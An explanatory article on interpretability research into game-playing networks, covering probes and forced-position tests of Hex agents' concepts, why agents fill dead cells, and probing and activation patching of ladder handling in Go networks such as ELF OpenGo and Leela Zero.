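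Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Recognizing a short-term concept requires information from across the board, because the chains have to reach the edges, and combining distant information may take more layers. Short-term concepts also bear directly on the next move, so the network may represent them close to the output that determines it. The study did not test either explanation.

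A simpler explanation is that short-term concepts overlap with winning. Layers close to the value output should contain a clear signal about who is winning, and a probe for a short-term bridge can use that signal. Probes on the final layers would then score best on short-term boards even if those layers represented bridges less clearly than the middle layers do.

Some of the difference could also come from the patterns themselves, because ladders and edge templates are only in the short-term group, while dead and captured cells are only in the long-term group. Comparing only the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span, which have both short-term and long-term versions, would avoid this. It would also help to know the best layer's margin over the others. If layers 5 and 8 scored 94.0 and 94.2 percent, the gap would be weak evidence that the concept is encoded mainly in layer 8.

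### Defending a bridge, move by move

Probes cannot show whether the agent plays well, so Lovering and colleagues built 100 forced positions for each positive concept, again with three seeds. To build a bridge test, they put the template at a random place on an empty board and joined its stones to the owner's two edges. They then ran the opponent's chains from the other two edges up to the template, so the opponent would win by breaking through it. Finally, they added the fewest random stones needed to make the position legal.

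Their boards had 9 by 9 cells, but 5 by 5 is enough to follow the idea. Black owns the top and bottom, White owns the left and right, and it is White's turn:

```
        a   b   c   d   e
  1     .   .   B   .   .
  2       .   .   B   .   .
  3         W   .   .   W   W
  4           .   B   .   .   .
  5             .   B   .   .   .
```

Black's stones on c2 and b4 form a bridge across b3 and c3. The c2 stone already connects to the top through c1, and the b4 stone connects to the bottom through b5. White has a stone on the left edge at a3 and a chain on d3 and e3 connected to the right edge.

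1. White, following the script, plays b3. This joins a3 and leaves c3 as the only gap in White's row.
2. Black, controlled by the agent, must play c3. The new stone touches both c2 and b4, so Black has an unbroken chain from top to bottom and wins.
3. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes c3 and wins with the row a3, b3, c3, d3, e3.

If White starts with c3 instead, Black has to answer b3. Each intrusion in the test therefore has one correct reply, and the agent's reply can be checked against the rules of the game. Larger templates can require a longer sequence of moves.

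In the tests by Lovering and colleagues, both the full agent and the policy network alone passed more often as training went on, and the full agent improved first. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. The paper plots pass rates over training rather than listing final percentages, so the results are better evidence of the clear rise across concepts than of small differences between them.

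The policy network's success is more informative than the full agent's, because the full agent could find c3 through search alone. With 60 empty cells, a random move would be c3 less than 2 percent of the time, so a network that regularly ranks c3 first must have learned something about positions like this one.

It is less certain what the agent has learned. Lovering and colleagues concede that an agent that simply blocked the opponent's nearly finished chain would pass every positive test. This problem arises because connecting the template to the edges puts both players one step from victory, which makes the correct answer clear.

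A harder test could leave gaps in both players' chains. Suppose Black's chain contains a second bridge further down, and White's chain also depends on bridges instead of solid rows of stones. If White attacks the first bridge, Black must still answer there, because White would otherwise have a guaranteed connection. But neither player can finish a chain on the next move, so a rule that only looks for an immediate win or loss would miss the reply, while an agent that understood virtual connections would find it. MoHex could check that the position has only one winning move.

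Daliri (2022), in *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, built a partly similar set of test positions from actual games on 6-by-6 and 8-by-8 boards. MoHex proved which moves won, and an agent's score was the proportion of positions in which it chose a winning move. These tests do not isolate a concept, since a move can win for many reasons, but they avoid artificial boards and do not require a chain to be one move from completion. Selecting the positions whose only winning move repairs a bridge would combine the strengths of the two methods.

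Daliri also gives a reason why an agent might play badly on artificial boards. An agent that trains against itself mostly sees sensible moves, so it may respond badly to a strange one. Agents learned faster, as measured by Daliri's tests, when some of their training games began with prescribed openings, which exposed them to more varied positions. Passing a test on Lovering and colleagues' artificial boards is therefore some evidence that an agent can generalize, but an agent might fail because the surroundings are unfamiliar rather than because it doesn't know the concept.

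### Which improved first, play or representation?

Scores on the behavioral tests began to improve about halfway through the checkpoints. For most concepts, they improved before the probe scores did. Both leveled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that MCTS finds a concept first and the network then learns it, as training pushes the policy network to imitate the search.

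A third measure rose even earlier, before the agent regularly chose the correct move. Lovering and colleagues counted how often the search gave the correct move a score more than one standard deviation above the average. For the bridge, they describe a stage of "pre-conceptual" information that became a usable skill about 60 percent of the way through the checkpoints.

The timing of the adjacency result suggested that this early information was not knowledge of the board's geometry. The match between similar cells and actual neighbors began to improve only after the first gains in play. The agent seemed to learn the board, simple patterns and complex patterns over roughly the same period, rather than one after another.

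This order depends on how one decides that learning has begun. Lovering and colleagues took the first improvement to be a 5 percent increase over the starting value. Pass rates and probe accuracies do not start from the same place, however. An untrained agent almost never finds the one correct reply, so its pass rate starts near zero, while a probe with two possible answers starts at 50 percent or more. If 5 percent means five percentage points, the share of the total gain needed to reach the threshold is

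f = 0.05 / (s_end − s_start)

where s_start and s_end are the first and final scores, written as fractions. Take a pass rate that climbs from 2 to 100 percent and a probe accuracy that climbs from 65 to 95, as round numbers for illustration. The pass rate crosses the threshold after 5 percent of its total gain, but the probe needs 17 percent. If the threshold is instead 5 percent of the starting value, the pass rate needs to rise by only a tenth of a point, which is 0.1 percent of its gain, while the probe needs 11 percent.

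Under either reading, play appears to improve first even when the two abilities develop at the same pace. Five points on a test of 100 boards is also only five boards, so chance could trigger the threshold early. The problem may be worse for the board's geometry. The plotted scores for adjacency run from about 0.92 to 0.98, so if the same rule applied, a 5 percent increase from the bottom of that range would be about three-quarters of the total gain.

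A fairer comparison would use the time at which each score reached half of its final gain, then do the same for a quarter and three-quarters. If play still came first each time, the conclusion would not depend on the threshold. Lovering and colleagues have released their code and results, so other researchers could check this without training a new agent. Both measures leveled off at about the same time, which gives some reason to expect a smaller gap.

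The comparison between the search and the policy network does not have this weakness, since both were tested on the same boards and scored on the same scale. The search passed first, but this does not quite mean that it discovered the concept on its own. The search procedure was identical at every checkpoint and only the network changed, so any improvement in the full agent's play must have come from better move probabilities or value estimates.

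For example, the value network might have come to rate Black's winning position after c3 slightly higher. That difference would lead the search to choose c3, even though the policy network still ranked the move low. The choice would enter the training data, and the policy network would learn to suggest the move directly. In this account, the search amplifies a weak signal already in the network. Lovering and colleagues allow for something similar, noting that the network could have represented concepts through its value estimates before the search used them.

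A search with no learned network can also respect virtual connections. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program for 13-by-13 Hex whose evaluation function is ordinary code that counts how many stones a player still needs to connect. In one run, the program with a search of 100 or 200 simulations lost most games against the same program without search. With 800 simulations it won 59 percent of games, and with 1,600 it won them all, because the deeper search had found bridges and positions with two ways to connect. The program needed far more than 64 simulations, but it played a larger game from the start, whereas the forced Hex tests begin a move or so from the end. An agent that uses search can therefore pass such tests without having learned the concept.

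### How much does a network absorb from its search?

Jones measured how far training can replace search in the same family of Hex agents. On the 9-by-9 board, an agent with ten times as much training could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a search of a single node. This fits the idea that the network takes over work the search used to do. But the result concerns overall strength, and an agent could improve in this way without learning any particular template.

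The transfer can also be incomplete. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained an AlphaZero agent on a game that ends in a tie with perfect play. The agent quickly became strong with search but played considerably worse when it chose moves from its policy network alone. Its two outputs also disagreed in one position, where the policy network picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. So a concept that shapes one output may have little influence on the other, and a test of the chosen move would not reveal the difference.

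The most direct evidence on absorption comes from Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to line up five stones. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) added a small handwritten module to the search during training that detected urgent moves, such as blocking a line of four in Gomoku or rescuing a Go group with one liberty. In its strict form, the module restricted the search to these moves whenever it found any. The network could learn from the module only through the moves that the search preferred and the games that followed.

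The experiment then turned the module off and measured how often the agent still made the necessary defensive move. Every test kept a search of 32 simulations, so the results show what remained without the module's help, not without search. The final test covered three training runs for each game:

| Module in training | Module in the test | Correct defenses, Gomoku | Correct defenses, Go |
|---|---|---|---|
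| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | about 100% | 99.6% |

When the module was removed, the agents kept some of what it had encouraged but lost most of the skill. The near-perfect scores in the last row are expected because the module itself supplies the right moves. In Go, training with the module clearly changed the policy network, raising the total probability it gave to urgent moves from 0.3 percent to more than 21 percent. In Gomoku, that share rose only from 2.5 to 3.4 percent. There, the training mainly changed the order of a few plausible moves, and the small search turned that slight preference into a different choice.

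A milder version of the module, which raised the probability of urgent moves without ruling out the others, taught the agents almost as well. This suggests that the network learns from which moves the search explores most, and that urgent moves do not have to be forced. The same mechanism could operate in ordinary AlphaZero training, where the search favors a bridge reply because it leads to better results.

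A further test on one Gomoku training run examined whether the agents had learned a general rule. On 271 new examples of familiar kinds of defense, the agent trained with the strict module answered 47 correctly and the agent trained without it answered none, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. On 1,500 positions with kinds of patterns that did not appear in the training families, they answered 67 and 48 correctly, respectively, a difference of 1.3 points. Turning the module back on produced 1,461 correct answers, so these positions were solvable. The agent trained with the module had mostly learned particular patterns, not the principle that connects them.

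These were weak players with little training. The Go agents had played only about 1,300 games against themselves on a full-size board, so strong programs may well generalize better. The single Gomoku run is also weak evidence for the exact figures. The experiment measured moves and probabilities, not internal representations, so it is evidence about whether a network learns to act as its search did, not whether it encodes a concept in the process.

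The failure on new shapes is still a useful warning for Hex. Jones's fully connected network does not automatically apply what it learns about a bridge in one corner to a bridge in another, as a convolutional network partly would. It could pass the behavioral tests by learning many local versions of the same reply. Lovering and colleagues moved their templates around the board but combined the results into one pass rate for each concept. Researchers could help show whether an agent learns a general pattern or many separate cases by reporting the policy network's pass rate at each location, or by training an agent on games in which bridges never arise in one region and then testing it there.

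## Why did the Hex agent still fill cells that cannot matter?

By the end of training, the Hex agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. It did less well with dead and captured cells, the two concepts that mark moves to avoid. Lovering and colleagues detected both concepts with probes, yet the agent still filled such cells in about a quarter of their tests. This is the clearest gap in the Hex study between what the agent encodes and what it uses, but it has more than one possible explanation.

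### What counted as a failure

For each test, Lovering and colleagues generated a board containing a dead cell or a set of captured cells, then let the agent play both sides until one won. The agent passed if neither side filled those cells. They used 100 boards for each concept, with three seeds. The pass rate rose during training, but at the end the agent still failed about 25 percent of the tests. They concluded that none of their four agents fully used the negative concepts.

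A dead cell is a stable target for a test like this. Henderson explains in *Playing and Solving the Game of Hex* (2010) that a dead cell stays dead however the game continues, so filling it always wastes a move.

The failure rate applies to whole games, which makes it look worse than a rate per move. Suppose a game lasts 40 more moves and each move has the same small chance q of filling the cell. Then

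1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰ = 0.25

which gives a q of about 0.007, or one such move in 140. Players who moved at random would do much worse. If the board starts with 60 empty cells and the players fill 40 of them, they will fill a given dead cell in two-thirds of games, and at least one of two captured cells in 89 percent.

Players are also less likely to fill the dead cell in a shorter game. If those random players filled only 20 cells, they would fill the dead cell in a third of games instead of two-thirds. An agent that learned to win sooner would therefore pass the test more often even if it learned nothing about dead cells, which could account for some of the improvement during training.

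### Unused, weak or irrelevant?

One explanation is that the network encodes dead cells but does not use the information to choose moves. The probes give some support to the first half of this explanation, since they detected both concepts better on real boards than on scrambled ones. But the labels recorded only whether a board contained the pattern, while a player has to know which cell is dead. A network could have a signal for tight clusters of black stones without marking the empty cell beside them.

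Another possibility is that the signal is too weak to be useful. Selectivity was lower for dead and captured cells than for the other long-term concepts. If the network often fails to encode that a cell is dead, then the agent fills it because it lacks that information, rather than because it fails to use it. The probes also used the starting boards, but the agent might fill the cell dozens of moves later, on a much fuller board. Even a high probe score would therefore not show what the network encoded when the agent made the bad move.

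The agent may also have no reason to avoid these cells, because training rewards it for winning and not for winning quickly. Lovering and colleagues favor this explanation and call it likely on their project page.

These explanations are compatible. If filling a dead cell rarely hurts the agent's chances of winning, training does little to make the network represent dead cells clearly, which would explain both the weak signal and the wasted moves.

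The network might also handle dead cells well in a way that the test cannot detect, because the test records only moves. A dead cell does not affect who wins, so a good value estimate should be the same whether the cell is black, white or empty. A value network could achieve this by giving the cell almost no weight on boards where it is dead, which would be a kind of sensitivity to the concept.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) write in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* that the agent encodes information about strategically irrelevant locations "yet still plays moves in those locations". They cite this to show that a model may be unable to apply a concept even when researchers can decode it from the activations. Their one-sentence summary is accurate, but it leaves out the lower selectivity and the three-quarters of tests in which the agent avoided the cells, so it tends to suggest that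 the agent does not use the knowledge. The test also measured the agent's behavior rather than its ability, and a player who is certain to win may fill a cell despite knowing that it is dead.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because choosing the wrong move in its test positions would usually lose the game. They studied LoGos, a language model trained to play Go and explain its moves, after fine-tuning it to name patterns and predict win rates. In 500 of their positions, one candidate move threatens to capture some stones, but the opponent does better by ignoring the threat. KataGo gives the player an average win rate of 3.8 percent after this move and 47.9 percent after a better one elsewhere. LoGos predicted win rates on opposite sides of 50 percent for the two moves in only 9 percent of the positions, or about 45, and it ranked the better move higher in 46.7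 percent of those. The sample is small, and LoGos is not an AlphaZero-style agent.

### Why training permits a wasted move

The position below shows how a move can be useless without being a mistake. Black again owns the top and bottom edges, and it is Black's turn. The x marks an empty dead cell.

```
        a   b   c   d   e
  1     B   .   .   .   .
  2       .   .   B   .   W
  3         W   .   .   .   x
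  4           .   B   .   .   W
  5             .   .   .   .   .
```

The cell e3 is dead because a stone there would add no new connection for either player. White's stones on e2 and e4 already touch the right edge, and a black stone on e3 could link only d3 and d4, which already touch each other.

Black is certain to win. The stone on c2 can reach the top through c1 or d1, the stones on c2 and b4 can join through b3 or c3, and the stone on b4 can reach the bottom through a5 or b5. Black needs three more stones to complete the connection, or four if it plays e3 first.

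The agent's training loss is the one given earlier for AlphaZero:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The result z is 1 for Black in both cases. If the value network estimates v = 0.99 for this position, the first term is 0.0001 whether Black wins in three moves or four. If the search gives e3 a substantial probability, the second term trains the policy network to do the same. The last term does not depend on the game, so no part of the loss favors a move that completes the chain over e3.

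Lovering and colleagues point out that the loss also has no discount factor, which would make later wins worth less. If each further black move multiplied the value of a win by 0.99, a win in three moves would be worth 0.970 and a win in four 0.961. The search would then slightly but consistently favor moves that finish the game.

White has no reason to choose carefully either. Every white move in this position loses against correct play, so an accurate value network would rate them all close to −1. The agent plays both sides in the dead-cell test, and a useless move by the losing side also counts as a failure.

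### The agent's endgames

Lovering and colleagues give two examples of the agent delaying a win. In one, Black can either complete the winning chain immediately or form a bridge that guarantees a win on the next turn. They ran the search 100 times from this position, and in most runs it gave the bridge move a higher probability than the winning move. The winning move had a value of 1, but the bridge move's value was also high.

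This board had 59 empty cells and the agent searches only 64 nodes, so it could not examine every move in much depth. When several moves have nearly the same value, the policy network's prior probabilities can easily determine which one the search favors.

The other example comes from a game the agent played against itself. Black has three bridges, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge, as on the small board above. Six moves would each complete part of the chain, but the agent sometimes played elsewhere, where its move had no meaningful effect on the position. According to the description, every available move has a value above 0.99, while the caption says only that most are above 0.98. Either way, most of the values are in the top 1 percent of a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers continued the game from this position 100 times, and the agent took more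 moves than necessary in 49 of them.

They suggest that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, may have done the same in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, commentators called AlphaGo's move 167 "slack". AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning, not the margin, so once that estimate was high, it could rate a move that gave up a few points as highly as any other.

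These examples show that the agent wastes moves when it is winning, but they do not show that this habit caused the failures with dead and captured cells. The two positions were chosen to illustrate the behavior, and the wasted moves are not described as filling dead or captured cells. The bridge move was even useful, although slower than winning at once.

For indifference to explain a 25 percent failure rate, the agent would also have to waste many moves. If the board has about 50 empty cells and a useless move is equally likely to land on any of them, each such move has a 2 percent chance of filling a particular dead cell, so it would take about 14 per game to reach 25 percent. That is possible if the randomly generated boards are often decided early, because the losing side may then have no preference among its remaining moves. Otherwise, something must make the agent more likely to choose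 these cells.

MoHex does not delay its wins in this way, because its programmers gave it a rule for finishing. MoHex is part of Benzene, a collection of Hex software. Benzene's *Playing in Determined States* (2011) describes the rule, which applies when the program has found a guaranteed connection between one player's edges. If MoHex is winning and can complete such a connection by moving first, it plays the key move of the smallest one. If it has only connections that hold even when the opponent moves first, it plays the cell shared by the most connections.

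Benzene also removes moves that it can prove are safe to ignore, so MoHex does not have to learn from experience that dead cells are useless. MoHex's efficient finishes therefore do not show that a strong player would learn to avoid wasted moves on its own.

### When a wasted move loses the game

Henderson divides Hex positions into three types: those Black wins regardless of who moves next, those White wins regardless, and those won by whoever moves next. The first two types are decided and the third is undecided. Filling a dead cell leaves the position's type unchanged and gives the opponent the turn, so it has the same effect as passing. This doesn't change the winner if the position is decided, but it turns a win into a loss if the position is undecided.

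Moving one white stone on the small board is enough to show the difference. Suppose White's stone is on b3 instead of a3, and it is still Black's turn:

1. If Black plays c3, the stones on c2, c3 and b4 form a chain. Black can still reach the top through c1 or d1 and the bottom through a5 or b5, so Black wins.
2. If Black fills e3 instead, White plays c3. The white stones on b3 and c3 can reach the left edge through a3 or a4, and they can reach the stone on e2 through d2 or d3. White wins.

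The cell e3 is dead on both boards. On the first board, the training loss does not penalize filling it. On the second, an agent that filled it would lose against a good opponent, so z would be −1 and training would discourage the move. An agent that filled dead cells in positions like the second would have a real weakness.

The published test gives each game a single pass or fail, and it counts a move into a dead cell the same whether or not the game is already decided. The 25 percent could therefore consist entirely of harmless moves, or it could include some that gave up a winning position.

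The agent's record against MoHex suggests that many of the failures were harmless. As Black, the agent lost 7.8 percent of its games against MoHex in total. Suppose a quarter of all these games, won or lost, had contained a wasted move of this kind, Black had made half of those moves, and all of Black's had come while the game was undecided. MoHex plays perfectly on this board, so Black would have lost at least 12.5 percent of the games. The comparison is rough, because the test boards contained random stones and a ready-made pattern, and the agent may play worse on them than in ordinary games.

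In undecided positions, the agent also has a reason to learn about dead cells, because a wasted move can lose the game and a small search has few simulations to spare for useless moves. Henderson reports that one Hex solver became ten times faster at solving all 7-by-7 openings when it treated one kind of captured cell as already filled. An agent that searches only 64 nodes could benefit similarly. The rise in pass rates during training may partly reflect this incentive, which would mean the agent was not wholly indifferent to these cells.

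### Captured cells that a player has to fill

The test for captured cells has a further problem, because players sometimes need to fill them. Seymour, whose guide was one of Lovering and colleagues' sources for the concepts, says that a player with a guaranteed connection may have to fill some of their own captured cells to complete the chain if the opponent refuses to concede. On their project page, however, Lovering and colleagues say that players should never fill dead or captured cells.

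On the first small board, Black has captured a5 and b5, but Black's chain cannot reach the bottom edge until Black fills one of them. In Jones's version of Hex, a player wins only by completing a chain between the two edges, so Black has to fill a captured cell even with perfect play. MoHex would have to do so too.

Some captured patterns lie beside a chain and never have to be filled, while others are the only link between two groups. A perfect player would fail a test that used a captured pair as such a link. How often this happened depends on where the templates were and which chains won.

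The opponent can also cause a failure by playing into the captured pair. This gains nothing if the owner answers, and it may waste the opponent's turn if the owner can safely ignore it. In self-play, the agent makes both moves, so it could fail the test as the opponent, then recognize the threat and answer correctly as the owner.

This exception does not apply to dead cells. Henderson notes that a player with a winning strategy always has one that never uses a dead cell, so filling a dead cell is never necessary. The dead-cell results are therefore clearer evidence of wasted moves. Lovering and colleagues plot the two concepts separately but summarize both with the same figure, 25 percent.

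### Why the positive tests were forced

Wasted moves are also why Lovering and colleagues tested the positive concepts in forced positions. An agent with another way to win can ignore an attack on its bridge, even if it knows the correct reply. When they tested the bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span and edge template without forcing, the agent passed less often, which shows that its score depended partly on whether a mistake would lose the game.

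The difference between the agent's results on positive and negative concepts may come partly from the tests. The agent had to use a bridge when it would otherwise lose, but it had to avoid dead cells throughout games in which filling one might not change the result. A fairer comparison would put the dead cell in an undecided position, like the one with White's stone on b3, where filling it loses the game.

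## What did probes and interventions find inside Go networks?

Lovering and colleagues probed their Hex agents and tested how they played, but did not alter their activations. In Go, researchers have used probes, behavioral tests and interventions, though mostly on different networks. Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks without testing their play. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (March 2023), Du changed the activations of another network, Leela Zero. Both Go studies and earlier tests of play examined ladders, so ladders allow the closest comparison.

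### A strong network and a weaker one

Tomlin and colleagues used their 9,524 annotated games to probe two policy networks. One came from ELF OpenGo, Facebook researchers' open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, which learned from self-play. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The other learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached the level of a good amateur on a public server.

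They fitted a separate linear probe for each rule-based pattern and each word, on the raw board and on each layer. They scored the probes by ROC AUC instead of accuracy because most labels are rare. For example, a term that appears in 15,000 of the 458,182 comments is absent from about 97 percent of them, so a probe that always predicted its absence would be about 97 percent accurate.

ROC AUC avoids this problem by measuring how well a probe ranks positions. It is the probability that a random position with the label gets a higher score than a random position without it, counting ties as half:

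AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three positions with the label score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. AUC is short for the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for answering "yes" changes.

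For each label, Tomlin and colleagues averaged the AUC over ten splits of the data and reported the best layer's average:

| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based patterns, average of 4 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments, average of 30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| *pincer* | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| *joseki* | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| *ko* | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| *wall* | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| *eye* | 0.67 | 0.73 |
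| *overplay* | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| *cut* | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| *up* | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| *opponents* (a control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Probes predicted Go terms better than control words, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. They also predicted the terms better from the imitation network than from a network of the same design with random weights. The activations therefore carry learned information that helps predict what a Go teacher will write about. Tomlin and colleagues report the random-weight comparison only for the words, so it is less clear how much of the high score for the rule-based patterns comes from learning. Even a random convolutional layer combines neighboring stones, which could make a wall easier for a probe to detect.

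A high AUC does not prove that a network represents the concept a word names. In ELF OpenGo, the ordinary word *opponents* was more predictable than every Go term except *pincer*. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words are correlated with particular game concepts. If so, a probe can predict a word by detecting something correlated with it, and this could also be true of some Go terms.

The two networks' scores were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 across the words, although one network was superhuman and the other played at an amateur level. How well a probe predicts a word seems to depend more on the word than on the network. Several of the larger differences, such as those for *ko*, *eye* and *atari*, may come from the networks' inputs, which describe repetition and liberties differently. This doesn't explain the difference for *overplay*. Recognizing an overly aggressive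 move requires some judgment of whether it will succeed, so the stronger network might have an advantage, but the study did not test this.

### A wall on the board and the word "wall"

The choice of label made a large difference for walls, eyes and cuts, which are among both the rule-based patterns and the words. Probes on ELF OpenGo averaged 0.98 across the four rule-based patterns, but scored 0.74 for the word *wall*, 0.73 for *eye* and 0.65 for *cut*.

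Detecting a wall only requires finding four stones of one color in a row. To predict that a commentator will write "wall", a probe also needs information about whether the wall matters at that moment and whether the student is likely to have missed it. The same distinction would apply to ladders, which a commentator can discuss even if no one has played one.

In both networks, probes detected the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the words in comments best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the comments correspond to more abstract features, which the networks compute later. That is plausible, but the words might also be easier to detect in later layers because comments often discuss which move is best, and a policy network's later layers help choose the move. For example, a probe for *cut* might do better there because cutting is a good move in the position,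 even if those layers don't represent cuts more abstractly.

Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns for the probes to detect, even though the rule used to label them ignores ladder breakers. Tomlin and colleagues mention that their imitation agent often misplayed ladders, and they suggest that future work could check whether probe scores predict such mistakes. They ran no behavioral tests and made no causal claims.

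### How ELF OpenGo played ladders

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) had already tested how well their agent of the same name played ladders. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where an early version of the program had played. They took the decisive position from each game, added rotated and mirrored copies, and measured how often the agent chose a mistaken move at different points in training.

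The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, stayed constant. When the developers lowered the learning rate, ladder play got worse before recovering. The agent still made mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

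Facebook AI (2019) reports that the program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to following a ladder across the whole board and memorize particular situations instead. Their test recorded the program's moves, not its activations, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

Good ladder play depends on predicting who will win the chase, which the probe did not have to do. The two studies together therefore don't show that ELF OpenGo encodes ladders but fails to use them.

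A later probe came closer to the concept that matters for play, which is whether a group caught in a ladder will escape. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a test on about 1.66 million ladders from human games, half of which ended in escape. The researchers froze each network and trained an added output to predict the outcome. On a separate set of 166,500 ladders, this output was correct 59.15 percent of the time for an ordinary residual network (a convolutional network in which each block adds to the activations it receives) and 80.01 percent of the time for a network that also had transformer layers.

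Always answering "escape" would score 50 percent. The residual network's 59.15 percent may understate what it encodes, because the test counted uncertain answers as wrong. An added output that was uncertain about 30 percent of the ladders and correct on 84.5 percent of the rest would get the same score. The gap between the networks is more informative because the same rule applied to both. Some of that gap could still come from the transformer layers making distant stones easier to read, whatever the network had learned about ladders. A comparison with random weights would help separate this effect from learned knowledge of ladders. Both networks learned from human games rather than self-play.

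### What Leela Zero does with a ladder breaker

Du studied ladders in Leela Zero, whose largest network has 40 residual blocks. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Leela Zero's training at times included data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, so the two aren't fully independent.

A small board shows the kind of choice involved. B and W mark black and white stones, x marks an empty point, and it is Black's turn:

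```
      a  b  c  d  e  f  g
  1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  2   .  .  .  .  B  B  .
  3   .  .  .  .  .  W  B
  4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
  6   .  x  .  .  .  .  .
  7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

1. Black starts the ladder at f4, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, on e3.
2. White extends to e3 and Black plays d3. The chase continues with White e4, Black e5, White d4, Black c4, White d5, Black d6 and White c5.
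3. If x is empty, Black plays b5 and the chase runs on to the edge, where Black captures the whole group.
4. If a white stone stands on x, White answers b5 with c6. This joins the group to the stone on b6 and gives it three liberties, so it escapes.

A good player therefore checks b6 before playing f4. Du measured whether Leela Zero's policy network also distinguished boards with a breaker from boards without one, using the 50 pairs. The network gave the ladder move an average log probability of −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, corresponding to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 percent. On these boards, the policy network responded to breakers as the concept requires.

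### Patching the ladder signal

Du then looked for the activations responsible for this drop. In each experiment, the network evaluated the board without a breaker, but with some activations replaced by those from the board with a breaker. Du scored each patch using the patching effect E from the bridge example, measured on the log probability of the ladder move. A score of 100 percent means the patch lowered this log probability as much as a real breaker would.

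Ordinary patching changes everything that later layers compute from the replaced activations. To trace individual routes, Du also used path patching, which changes only what travels along a chosen route. This works because each layer of a residual network adds its result to the activations it receives and passes on the sum. If x is a layer's input and f(x) is the result it computes, Leela Zero's layers return

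x′ = ReLU(x + f(x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This last step means that the output is not quite a plain sum. Du dealt with it by defining g(x) = ReLU(x + f(x)) − x, which gives x′ = x + g(x) without changing what the network computes. Information can then either pass through a given layer's g or skip it. In a network with three such layers, there are eight routes from input to output.

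Path patching showed that the layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move. But these layers, especially layers 0 to 4, had a large effect through later layers. Du therefore searched layers 0 to 4 for a signal that the rest of the network might be using.

Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Replacing just channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9 percent. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7 percent. For channel 118, the patched log probability is

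−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88

This corresponds to a probability of about 5.6 percent, so changing one channel in five layers lowered the ladder move's probability from 39.7 percent to close to the 3.4 percent it gets with a real breaker. The same calculation for channel 244 gives about 27 percent.

The percentages depend on the scale. If the drop were measured in ordinary probabilities instead of logarithms, channel 118 would account for about 94 percent of it and channel 244 for about 35 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot be shares of a fixed total. Channel 118 has a much larger effect than channel 244 on either scale.

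The patch is direct evidence that the network causally uses the breaker signal. Neither the Hex study nor the probes on ELF OpenGo provide this kind of evidence. The signal is nearly sufficient to make the network reject a working ladder, and the reverse patch would test whether it is also necessary.

### Why the signal appears so early

The signal cannot appear immediately, because information can travel at most two points in any direction per convolutional layer in Leela Zero. Each layer applies two 3-by-3 filters in succession, and each filter combines a point only with its immediate neighbors. On the small board, information from b6 therefore needs two layers to reach f4, four columns away.

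In Du's main example, the breaker was far enough from the ladder move that information about it needed at least four layers to get there. Channel 118 was very different on the two boards by layer 4, so the network had the signal almost as soon as its design allowed.

This timing is evidence against the idea that the network plays out the ladder internally, one move after another. Du found channels whose activations looked like a ladder unfolding across the board, but these channels had no causal role in the network's evaluation of the ladder. The activations alone could easily have led someone to conclude that the network was searching ahead. Du concludes that Leela Zero evaluates ladders with simple heuristics.

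That conclusion is strongest for nearby breakers. Five layers can carry information a distance of roughly ten points, but a full-size board is 18 points from edge to edge. So by layer 4, a breaker in the opposite corner could not affect channel 118 at the start of the ladder. The channel might still have a signal near the breaker, but later layers would have to carry it across the board, so they may matter more for these ladders.

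### What channel 118 represents

Du calls channel 118 a breaker indicator. It doesn't seem to detect ladders. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy network's output changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network must detect that a ladder has started, and Du does not explain how.

It is also unclear how precisely the channel distinguishes a breaker from other stones. A white stone on b6 stops the ladder on the small board, but one a few points off the path would not. Comparing these two boards would be a stricter test than adding or removing a breaker, since both contain an extra white stone. If patching channel 118 between them also changed the ladder move, the signal would be hard to explain as a general response to white stones in that area.

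Du only partly explains how the signal forms. Du traced it back through layers 0 to 3 and found 154 important combinations of layer and channel, so many channels help compute the signal even though it passes through only channel 118. Together, these combinations recovered 31.5 percent of the difference between the boards with and without a breaker, or about two-fifths of channel 118's own effect.

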